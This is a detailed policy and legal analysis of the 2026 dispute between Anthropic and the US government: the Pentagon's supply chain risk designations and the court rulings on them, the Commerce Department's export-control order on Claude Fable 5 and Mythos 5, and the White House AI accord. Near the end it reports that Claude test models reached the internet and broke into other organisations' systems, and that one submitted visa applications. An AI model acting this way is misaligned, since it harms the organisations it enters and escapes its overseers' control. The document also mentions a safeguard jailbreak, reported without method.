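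Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the changeover. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

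Agencies with no role in combat obeyed within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that Friday, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove Claude from the agency's website. Michael did not finish the four-page memorandum giving the reasons until Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and said he thought they were "very close".

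The sequence suggests that Hegseth decided on the punishment first and his officials then wrote the justification. It also suggests that Michael still expected to make a deal, so the designation may have been partly a bargaining move.

### What each threat can do

The government used or threatened five different powers against Anthropic, apart from Trump's order to civilian agencies.

| Threat | What the company would lose | Main legal difficulty | Position in mid-November 2026 |
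|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a contract | The Pentagon's own business | Officials may not do it to punish speech | Still available |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Work on national security systems | The risk must come from an "adversary" | Struck down in California |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | A place in the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it | Judges disagree about how far the statute reaches | Upheld in Washington, rehearing requested |
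| Ban on contractors' dealings | All business with companies that supply the military | No statute allows it | Struck down in California |
| Defense Production Act | The freedom to turn down a defence order | Nobody has tested it on the training of a model | Threatened but not used |

Ending a contract is the government's simplest option. The Pentagon can choose its suppliers, and Judge Lin said repeatedly that her orders did not require it to keep using Claude. The main constitutional limit concerns the government's motive. At a hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no, and Lin wrote that the law already prohibited ending a contract for that reason.

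**Section 3252** of Title 10 dates from 2010, when Congress worried that global supply chains had exposed military systems to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from systems used for intelligence, command or weapons. To do so, the secretary must:

1. consult procurement officials and, under the department's own rules, obtain a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence;
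2. determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available;
3. notify congressional committees and explain which less intrusive measures the department considered.

The secretary cannot use this section to exclude a company from other agencies, or to stop defence contractors from using its products in unrelated work. Lawfare argued in an early analysis of the dispute that Congress wrote the section for threats from foreign adversaries, and that both the designation and the wider ban probably went beyond what it allows.

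Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the administrative law blog Notice & Comment calls rarely used. A company that receives notice of an exclusion has 60 days to challenge it in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on March 9, contesting the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit and everything else in California.

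**The ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic** was much broader than either designation. A company that sold boots to the army would have had to stop using Claude to write its advertisements. Taken literally, the ban could also have cut Anthropic off from the cloud companies that run its models, since the largest also work for the military.

The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised this ban and argued that Hegseth therefore could not have meant what he had written. Lin rejected this argument because Hegseth had never withdrawn the statement and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly giving future contracts to other companies. Several law firms had already suggested that defence contractors reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

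The threat affected Anthropic's business even though it had no legal basis. Lin suspended the measures on March 26 with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. In the four weeks before that, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

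### Whether the Defense Production Act could force retraining

Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided what the government could have compelled Anthropic to do under it. Wilfully refusing a priority defence order under the act is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for an AI company, but its executives would worry about prison.

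The answer probably depends on which of three things the government ordered.

The government's case is strongest when it seeks continued supply of the existing model. The Pentagon already used Claude Gov, so an order to keep delivering it would look much like an order for more of what a factory already makes.

If the government ordered the same model without the two restrictions, Anthropic would have to remove a contract term, which requires no engineering. But Commerce Department regulations under the act let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy was one of those terms, since the Pentagon had accepted it for two years. The government could reply that Congress did not intend suppliers to use their terms of sale to decide how the army fights.

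Anthropic's position looks strongest if the government orders it to retrain Claude to do what it now refuses to do. The same regulations generally let a supplier turn down an order for something it does not supply. Lin found that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new one to replace it, so the order would be for a product that does not yet exist. Anthropic could also argue, as the trade associations did, that the government was compelling it to change an expressive product.

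The government has a decent answer to the first of these arguments. Anthropic trained Claude Gov specifically for national security customers, so officials could claim that the company regularly supplies custom models. Even if a court agreed, the government would still need people who objected to the job to do it well.

The act might therefore have kept Claude available to the Pentagon, and might also have removed the contract terms. It is doubtful that the act could force a company to retrain a model, and a government that wanted this would be legally safer asking Congress for a new law.

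### Why the wider ban mattered more than the contract

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it reported run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion, so the contract made up at most about 0.7 percent of its revenue. Anthropic was growing fast enough that it could replace that revenue fairly quickly if it lost the contract.

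The ban on contractors threatened much more. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent. It expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue. If that means at least $2 billion, the measures would have cost 20 times as much as a year of the contract:

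$2,000 million ÷ $100 million = 20

If a company thought the measures had only a 5 percent chance of surviving in court, its expected loss from them would be 5 percent of $2 billion, or $100 million, as much as it would lose by losing the contract. Hegseth's announcement was therefore a serious threat, even though his lawyers later declined to defend its broadest part.

The estimate came from Anthropic, which had an incentive to make the harm look large. The government pointed out that the company's revenue was growing in April and June. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting Anthropic by then, and the government did not offer a competing estimate.

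Anthropic refused despite the risk. It may have expected the courts to help, or thought that complying would do it more harm, through lost staff and reputation, than refusing. The company said that removing the restrictions would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started it. A threat to a company's revenue is less effective when its leaders think compliance would damage something they value more.

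The government also weakened its threat in court. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that the company would have been punished even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms on February 27, though Hegseth had offered three days earlier to spare it if it accepted. If Anthropic would have been punished either way, the threat gave it no reason to accept.

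### The ruling in California

On August 27, Lin decided most of the case for Anthropic without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. She found that the government had broken the law in three ways.

The first was retaliation against speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Once Anthropic had shown that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken them anyway. It argued that the refusal alone would have led to the same result, but Lin disagreed. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised Claude. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memorandum cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason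 its risk had grown.

The government replied that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. This objection is reasonable, and Michael's email of March 4 gives it some support. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the email. She could believe that the government would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing Anthropic, but she saw that as a sign of retaliation.

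Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because it gave the company no chance to respond before imposing the measures. A response might have corrected a serious mistake in Michael's memorandum, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's technical staff explained in sworn statements that the company could not do this, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers then relied on the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it, so officials had time to hear from Anthropic first.

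Finally, Lin ruled that the section 3252 designation and the contractor ban exceeded Hegseth's powers. The risk assessment should have come from the undersecretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable but did not discuss any.

However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she dismissed one of its claims against agencies such as NASA, which had taken only interim steps.

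The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander could want to avoid that uncertainty, but Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to do so by no longer using Claude. The institute's argument supports the Pentagon dropping Anthropic better than it supports requiring the housing finance regulator to do the same.

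### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. In April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the panel weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

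On September 25 the panel upheld the designation two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national security risk.

Katsas relied on two pieces of evidence. Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, which had already stopped it from doing things government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. Since Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contractual restrictions through training, Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude would "fail to engage" when needed.

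The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its advocacy on AI policy. On due process, it held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let it contest them. But according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the company received a notice on March 4 and did not receive the determination until March 19, ten days after it had sued.

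The majority also accepted that the Pentagon had made procedural errors but treated them as harmless. It wrote that a hearing before the designation "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, a passage that Anthropic later quoted to the full court. Lin had considered a similar argument about section 3252 and concluded that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. The majority's prediction seems more realistic, given how firmly he had announced his decision. But it is an uncomfortable reason to excuse the errors, because an official could then avoid a hearing by making up his mind early enough.

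Henderson dissented because she thought the government had read the 2018 act far too broadly. In her view, Congress had passed it to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk designation as a national security threat.

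### Why the judges saw different risks

The two courts described some of the same technology very differently. Lin emphasised that Anthropic could not alter a model after deployment, whereas Katsas was concerned with what the company could do during training. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company can train a model to refuse a task, deliver the model, and then be unable to change its behaviour.

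They also interpreted Claude's refusals differently. The example in the California case was from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude rejected some prompts in 2025. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The overseas operation is apparently the one in Venezuela, and Anthropic's questions about it had alarmed Michael. Lin found that the company took no action to stop Claude's use there and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

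These facts make deliberate sabotage look very unlikely. They are less reassuring about accidental refusals in combat, which testing may miss. But every supplier's models carry that risk, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box AI. Katsas's reasoning could also encourage companies to keep quiet about their safeguards, because announcing them gives the Pentagon evidence for a designation, while similar refusals trained into a model without disclosure may go unnoticed until the model fails.

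### "Adversary" and "any person"

The wording of the two statutes explains part of the disagreement. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read these words as describing hostile, covert acts. On that reading, a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by openly insisting on contract terms, even stubbornly.

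Section 4713 refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, so the company does not have to be an enemy. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the rehearing petition quotes the majority as defining "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that definition, the test is what Anthropic does to its product, regardless of its reasons.

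Suppose a company sells the Pentagon software for controlling drones and openly trains it never to fire without a human's approval. On Lin's reading of section 3252, the secretary could not designate the company, because it is not an adversary and has hidden nothing. He probably could on the majority's reading of section 4713, because the company controls how the software operates and a drone that doesn't fire might disrupt a mission. Henderson would presumably say the secretary could use neither statute. The word "manipulate" follows "sabotage" in the list, which somewhat supports her view that Congress meant hostile interference.

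"Any person" is clearly wider than "adversary", and Congress wrote it eight years later. But the majority's definition of "manipulate" probably mattered more. Every software company arranges and controls how its product operates. If that counts as manipulation, the main limit on the secretary is that he must have a reasonable fear of disruption, and judges defer to him about that during a war.

Both courts were applying the same First Amendment, so the wording cannot explain why they disagreed about the Constitution. The difference in scope may matter more. Lin was judging a package that included a ban on unrelated private business and an order to agencies with no military role, measures that are hard to explain except as punishment. The D.C. Circuit was judging the Pentagon's exclusion of a product from its own supply chain, which it could more easily attribute to the failed negotiation.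 A judge could consistently strike down the package and uphold the exclusion, though Lin and Katsas plainly also disagreed about the government's motives.

### The appeals since September

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to hear the case again. The Vanguard USA reports that it raised four objections:

- The majority turned a statute about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor.
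- Hegseth bypassed the statute's protections, which give a company notice and a chance to respond.
- The ruling conflicts with the circuit's own decisions on due process.
- The majority ignored straightforward evidence of retaliation.

Anthropic also warned that American companies would now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 18 the government asked the court to reject the company's request for rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with Henderson's dissent, which described a choice facing any contractor. Even so, appeals courts grant few such requests.

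The request was still pending then, and the two sides had evidently not settled. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but the appeal was on hold while the parties waited for the ruling in Washington. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about retaliation, the Supreme Court will have more reason to take the dispute.

Congress could settle the statutory question sooner by stating whether section 4713 requires a hostile purpose. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, but the bill covers incident reporting and would not obviously decide whether a supplier can refuse to allow a particular use of its technology.

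### What the government obtained

The Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court intervenes. Other suppliers had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so it could enforce the exclusion without giving up frontier AI. Before the ultimatum, it had also used ordinary bargaining to get Anthropic to agree to drop most of its restrictions.

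The government gained access to Anthropic's next important model, Mythos, while the two sides were in court and shortly after officials had labelled the company a national security risk. Anthropic voluntarily briefed senior officials on the model, gave government partners access, and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. Lin noted news reports in April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model.

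The threats did not get the Pentagon the two uses it had demanded. Anthropic had not agreed to either use by November, and nobody had forced it to train a different model. The government also failed to make other agencies and private companies abandon Claude permanently, although it frightened some of them for a few weeks.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling may help the Pentagon more in its next dispute. A supplier that refuses an essential term now has to take the threat of a section 4713 designation seriously, whereas before September its lawyers could have dismissed it. A frontier company with billions of dollars in commercial sales can survive exclusion from Pentagon work, but a smaller company that sells mainly to the military would probably have to accept the term.

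## Whether a government can decide who may use a model

The Pentagon's threats did not make Anthropic lift its last two restrictions on Claude, but when the Commerce Department told the company in June 2026 to serve fewer people, it obeyed the same day. A government can usually stop a company from making a sale more easily than it can force one. Customers reach Anthropic's models over the internet, so the company can shut a model off at once, and an official can check by trying to log in.

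### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred it from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, the Miami Herald reports.

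He had sent an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a specified export. The department has often used these letters to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular customers in China, and public restrictions often follow, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. BIS can act quickly this way because it doesn't have to publish a draft rule or wait for comments.

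Lutnick's letter named two products and covered all foreigners worldwide, whereas earlier letters typically concerned named buyers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the letter as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

### How using a model can count as an export

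American export rules can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a "deemed export". For example, if a company in Ohio shows controlled chip designs to a visiting Brazilian engineer, it has exported them to Brazil under these rules.

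Lutnick applied this idea to a chatbot. His department apparently believes that Anthropic exported Fable 5 whenever it let a foreign national prompt the model and receive a reply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that the department will defend this view by pointing to distillation, in which users ask a model an enormous number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. A user might therefore obtain some of the technology without access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

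### Why Americans lost access too

The letter allowed Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone. It later explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

A user's location would not have established their nationality, since a French student in Boston connects from an American address. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. If an American insurer had built Fable 5 into its claims system and employed contractors in Manila, Anthropic would see requests from the insurer's account but might not know who had typed them. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every internal tool and automated workflow that could send a request to either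 model.

The government's power over foreigners extended to hundreds of millions of users because Anthropic had no way to check their identity. If the company builds an identity check, it would lose only its foreign customers under a similar letter, and it could resist more easily. But officials would also have a much more precise tool, since they could exclude chosen nationalities without the embarrassment of cutting off American businesses.

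### How the order ended

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with hacking. How serious this was is disputed. Press reports summarised in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describe a method that gave unrestricted access to the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code.

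Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. It says the researchers had got the model to identify several flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including two from OpenAI and one from China, could produce the same demonstration. The company ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting this result, but it named the models, and a government with the Amazon report could easily have repeated the comparison.

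Access returned in two steps. According to Reddie (2026), Lutnick wrote in a June 26 letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An attached list named the partners, and the exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also noted Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain the phrase.

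The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic passes those requests to an older model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

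Anthropic also made four promises to the government, some of which continued existing work:

- earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, meaning techniques that bypass a model's safeguards;
- staff and computing power for joint security research;
- help in writing a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

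These promises go well beyond fixing one filter. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. That test is looser than checking whether a particular bypass still works, so a company trying to pass it would be wise to offer more than a technical repair.

### The government's reasons and the company's objections

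Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order at a congressional hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member asked him about a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and he named CAISI as the office responsible for such assessments.

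His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers thought highly even of the original safeguards. Both accounts could be true, since officials may find a safeguard excellent and still consider the remaining risk too high. Outsiders can't tell whether they are, because the government has not published its assessment.

The government had a better case for acting fast than its explanation suggests. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. If officials honestly believed that a bypass could give the public those abilities, they could not spend months writing a rule. Delay could allow irreversible harm, such as an attack on a hospital, while a model blocked by mistake can be restored, as this one was in three weeks.

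Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. The company doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that "all new model deployments" at the leading companies would essentially stop if one narrow bypass justified a recall.

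Yet the company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The disagreement was therefore about evidence and procedure, unlike the Pentagon dispute, which was about what the company should be willing to sell.

Members of Congress had similar complaints about procedure. In a June 18 letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked what criteria the department would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether the department had sent such letters to other developers. At the July hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to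 approve the department's letter. He expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply chain risk. Officials soon asked OpenAI to restrict a new model as well, which counts somewhat against this. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties, so the suspicion is plausible.

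### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some factual basis for concern about military intelligence use, given what the models can reportedly do. But the firm knows of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreign person in the world, including people with no connection to military intelligence.

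A more basic doubt is whether answering a prompt releases any technology. Users see a reply, but not the weights or source code. BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let BIS regulate remote access. The bill suggests that BIS lacks this power now, though legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

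Harvard Law Review also compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. An expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not turn every conversation with a model into an export. The department could reply that distillation is much more practical than the analogy implies, and quote Anthropic's complaints about Chinese laboratories.

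Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested instead that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter covered whole models and did not identify any such item.

The administration had also given up a route that might have been clearer. President Biden's AI diffusion rule would have created an export category for model weights, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it stifled innovation.

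On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. A week later the department lifted the controls, which restored the customer's access to the model and gave the courts less reason to decide whether the order was legal. A legally doubtful order can still be effective if it lasts only 18 days. Anthropic's executives would have risked prosecution if they had disobeyed the order to test it, and they could reasonably expect to negotiate faster than a judge could rule.

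### Voluntary testing with a threat behind it

American presidents have mostly tried gentler methods. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them the following year, according to the White House (2024). Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, required developers to share safety-test results with officials but did not let officials block a release.

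Trump's own order came on June 2, 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter. He had been due to sign an earlier version on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns (BGR, 2026). The text of the scaled-back version is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The arrangement should work like this:

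1. Officials develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will qualify.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

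Every step is optional for the company. Trump also included a clause saying that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing of new models, but Anthropic needed a licence ten days later.

Strictly speaking, there is no contradiction, because the clause only prevents officials from using that part of the order as their authority for licensing, and another clause preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. But a developer who had read the order as a promise would have been badly misled. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had already pointed out that the order was formally voluntary but created a substantial process for reviewing models before release.

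OpenAI's next launch shows how a voluntary system can work after the government has punished a rival. DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Mayer Brown, without naming the company, records that another developer released its new models first to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter. The developer had told officials who the partners were and called the restriction a short-term step.

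Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary process. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be cautious, or may have wanted good relations with Washington. But it had just seen its closest competitor lose its best product overnight, and this very likely affected its answer.

### The White House accord

By September, Washington was more worried about what models might do during testing than about what people might do with them. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump responded on September 29 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six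 executives, rather than issuing another order. "Super Intelligence" is his new name for AI in general.

Amodei signed for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The others were Elon Musk of xAI, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and the heads of Google and Meta, Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg. Amazon, whose researchers had set off the June dispute, was not among the signatories. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

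1. **Internal controls** to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as deployment. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator**, independent of the company, to assess the same controls.
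4. **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from everyone else and make sure that the company acts on them.

The accord imposes no legal penalty on a signatory that ignores its terms. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Business Standard notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, who may worry about losing the client by being too strict.

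A company that broke the promise could still face consequences. It would embarrass a president who had staked some of his reputation on the accord, and his administration showed in June how quickly it can block a product. The signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

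None of the four layers gives the government a say in when a model is released or who the customers are. The accord gives the government less control over who may use a model than the June 2 order, which at least offers officials an early look and a role in choosing the first users.

### Clayton's task force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Clayton, a corporate lawyer by background, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. Financial Express'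 *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high", which gives no sign that he is looking for reasons to delay releases.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and, according to the White House, discussed no new laws or rules. But its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action" and a failure to take responsibility would not be tolerated. Judging by *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), they did not say what they would do about a company that did any of these things.

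Michael is to build a system for laboratories to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. Early reports would be valuable, because officials learned of the Fable 5 bypass from another company's research. But Michael also wrote the memorandum that justified the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. A laboratory might hesitate to report its failures promptly and candidly if it thought he might later use the reports against it.

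The accord itself became a little firmer on December 3, when officials met the six signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed its internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
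| January 31, 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 (an aim) | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The deadlines make it easier to check whether companies keep their promises, such as hiring an auditor by December 31. The quality of the work will be much harder to judge because the minimum standards are internal. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

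### Control over release and control over training

The is-informed letter is by far the most powerful of these instruments. For two weeks, nobody outside Anthropic could lawfully use either model unless the company could establish that the user was not a foreign national. After that, the government approved Mythos 5's customers from a list. But the letter's legal basis is weak, and its power depends on the developer keeping the model on servers it controls. If a company had published the weights, the government could not have used a letter to recall the downloaded copies. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, an exception that even Anthropic could plausibly have claimed, according to Harvard Law Review.

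The government has much less control over training. Lutnick's letter led to a filter that screens requests to Fable 5. It placed no requirements on what Anthropic teaches its next model, how many chips it uses or when it stops training. Under the June 2 order, officials can test a model that a developer chooses to show them, but they can't order changes to it. The accord does cover training, but the company does the monitoring and decides what to do about the results.

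Export law does give a government one indirect way to influence how a company develops its models. The deemed-export theory is most convincing for employees who work directly with a model's weights, because they have access to the technology itself. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, so a government that refused licences for them could seriously slow a company's work on its next model, though it still could not tell the remaining staff what to build. Lutnick's first letter covered these foreign employees, but he exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

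Officials can also influence training without giving orders. A developer that expects the NSA to test its next model for hacking ability, and fears a restricted launch, might train it to be worse at hacking. Or it might build the more capable model and keep it for its own use, where rules about customers do not apply. In that case, the government would be watching the wrong stage of development. The break-ins that led to the accord happened during companies' own tests, and Stan reports that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

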